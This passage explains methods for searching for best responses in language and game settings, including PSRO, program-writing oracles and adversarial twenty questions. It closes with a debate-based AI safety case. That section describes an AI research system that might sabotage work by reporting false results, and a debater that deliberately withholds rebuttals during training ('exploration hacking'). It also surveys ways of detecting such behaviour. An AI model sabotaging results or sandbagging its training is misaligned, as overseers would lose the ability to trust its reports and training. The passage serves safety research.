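This is stronger evidence than a win rate against chosen opponents, since each new opponent could adapt to its target. But it comes from one small model and one training method, and a different opponent might still find a lie that works. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment players had themselves become greedy, and a player who always demands everything is also hard to exploit. The game is also not zero-sum, so an opponent can gain without the player losing, and Piche and colleagues acknowledge that a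 worst-case guarantee is hard to define in such games.

### Adding a new response each round

A single search tests one fixed policy. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) repeat the search to build a policy that is harder to exploit. The method starts with a small set of policies and repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies against one another to fill in a payoff table.
2. Compute an equilibrium mix for that table.
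3. Search for a best response to the mix. The program that does this is called the oracle.
4. Add the response to the set.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the set contains only "always rock". The oracle adds paper. The equilibrium of the new table is to always play paper, so the oracle adds scissors. The next equilibrium plays each gesture a third of the time, no response gains anything against it, and the process ends. Finding no gain proves that the mix is an equilibrium only if the oracle is exact, because a sampling oracle may have missed the right response.

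In the fruit-trading game, the oracle used by Gemp and colleagues asks a language model for new instructions, scores each against the current mix and returns the best. The equilibrium of the four original instructions relied mainly on "submissive". The oracle then added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic", in that order. A useless instruction can enter the set through a lucky score, though the next payoff table can correct this if it comes from new games. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that a finite number of rounds can never explore all of language.

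*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write each best response as a computer program. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the current opponents' code or a summary of how they played. The method can keep the first program, have the model revise it up to ten times, or use AlphaEvolve, a system that keeps many versions of a program and has a model modify the best ones. The resulting programs are much easier for people to read than a neural network.

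The two games were rock-paper-scissors, played in matches of 1,000 rounds, and Leduc hold'em, played in matches of 100 hands, so neither uses free text. Hennes and colleagues played the final mix against a fixed set of opponents and measured its average loss to the opponent that did best against it.

| Oracle | Rock-paper-scissors | Leduc hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 25.2 | 4.4 |
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | 423.2 | 58.4 |

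Search quality made a large difference. In Leduc, accepting the first program gave a loss of 19.6, and allowing revisions reduced it to 9.8. In rock-paper-scissors, a model that got no information about its opponents wrote programs that lost 614.2 to the most successful one.

However, the fixed set contained 43 programs for rock-paper-scissors and only three players for Leduc. One always called, another folded whenever it could, and the third played a near-equilibrium strategy for a single hand. The worst losses in Leduc always came against the third, which profits from mistakes but never adapts to exploit them. In limit hold'em, highly exploitable programs still lost very little to strong opponents. The 4.4 is therefore probably well below what an opponent trained against the programs could win.

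### Twenty questions with an adversary

Some games are easier to test because only one side uses language. In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) studied a version of twenty questions in which an opponent picks the item that will take longest to identify. The questioner can ask any yes-or-no question, but the opponent can only choose from a known list of items, so a tester can find the questioner's worst case by trying every item.

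One of their examples has three items: *Oppenheimer*, Alan Turing and *A Beautiful Mind*. Each of the three possible questions gets a "no" for a different item and a "yes" for the other two. A questioner who always asks them in the same order needs two questions in the worst case. A questioner who picks the first question at random identifies the item with that question a third of the time, so the average is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 questions, whichever item the opponent chose. But if only two of the three questions are available at the start, the opponent can pick the item that neither singles out, and the questioner then needs two questions, a third of a question more than the average with all three available.

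In practice, Cui and colleagues had a language model propose a short list of questions for each set of remaining items and computed an equilibrium over those questions. This restriction can make the questioner's best worst-case result look worse than it would be with free choice, but never better. Finding the questioner's best response is much harder than finding the opponent's. Even for a known item, deciding whether k questions are enough to rule out all the others is NP-complete.

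Calls to the language model took most of the time. Building the full game for 25 items took five to six hours and produced 3,763 information sets, fewer than the first betting round of limit hold'em has. For larger lists, the program looked only a few questions ahead. Its worst case was better than that of the other methods in every setting the researchers tested. They assumed that the model answering the questions never makes a mistake.

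The next table shows where free text entered each test, and what the search for a response could change.

| Test | Free text in the game | What the search could change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemp and colleagues | Yes | The instruction for writing messages |
| Shen and colleagues | In the negotiations | A written strategy |
| Foster | No | One of two actions |
| Timbers and colleagues | No | Every legal move |
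| Piche and colleagues | Yes, plus a number of coins | The model's weights, and so any message |
| Hennes and colleagues | No | A program |
| Cui and colleagues | The questions only | The item, or a question from a short list |

### Unexplored strategies in debate training

The search for best responses also matters for a proposed use of debate in AI safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The system would do AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. Its developers would train it through debates in which one copy defends an answer and another challenges it.

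The argument depends on debate rules that make honesty the best strategy for both sides. If training has reached an approximate equilibrium of such a debate, the system should be honest most of the time. An approximate equilibrium is enough because deployment would be limited to settings where a few errors do little harm.

High rewards and steady win rates can't show that training has reached an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no player could earn much more by switching strategies. Suppose the defender gives a false answer and the challenger never tries the one rebuttal that would expose it. The defender keeps winning, training reinforces the false answer, and the results look stable. The challenger might have missed the rebuttal by chance. It might also avoid the rebuttal deliberately to keep training from reinforcing it, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. They therefore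 ask for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models haven't left high-reward strategies untried.

Two of their suggestions use methods described above. One is to sample many responses from a trusted model and see how well the best one scores. If 30,000 independent samples contain no winning rebuttal, we can be 95% confident that the model produces one less than about once in 10,000 attempts. But a more capable debater might find one easily, and the result applies only to one point in one debate.

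The other suggestion is to continue training the challenger while the defender stays fixed. If the defender's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that the challenger had not been holding back. The experiment with GPT-OSS-120B shows that such training can find an unexpected lie in free text using modest computing power. However, a challenger that deliberately avoids certain arguments might keep avoiding them during the extra training, so training a separate model as well would help.

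Both methods can prove an equilibrium claim false by finding a response that earns much more. To support the claim, developers need an upper limit on what any response could earn, and a failed search doesn't provide one. Buhl and colleagues said in 2025 that nobody yet knew how to get robust exploration guarantees, and they expected this to require new methods for examining a model's internal workings.

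Developers can measure how often a search misses weaknesses by planting some. For example, they could train a defender to concede whenever the challenger uses a particular unusual argument, then run the search without revealing the argument. If the search finds nine out of ten planted weaknesses, its failure to find any in the real defender is more reassuring than if it had found only one. The test is informative only if the planted weaknesses are about as hard to find as real ones, which nobody can check directly.
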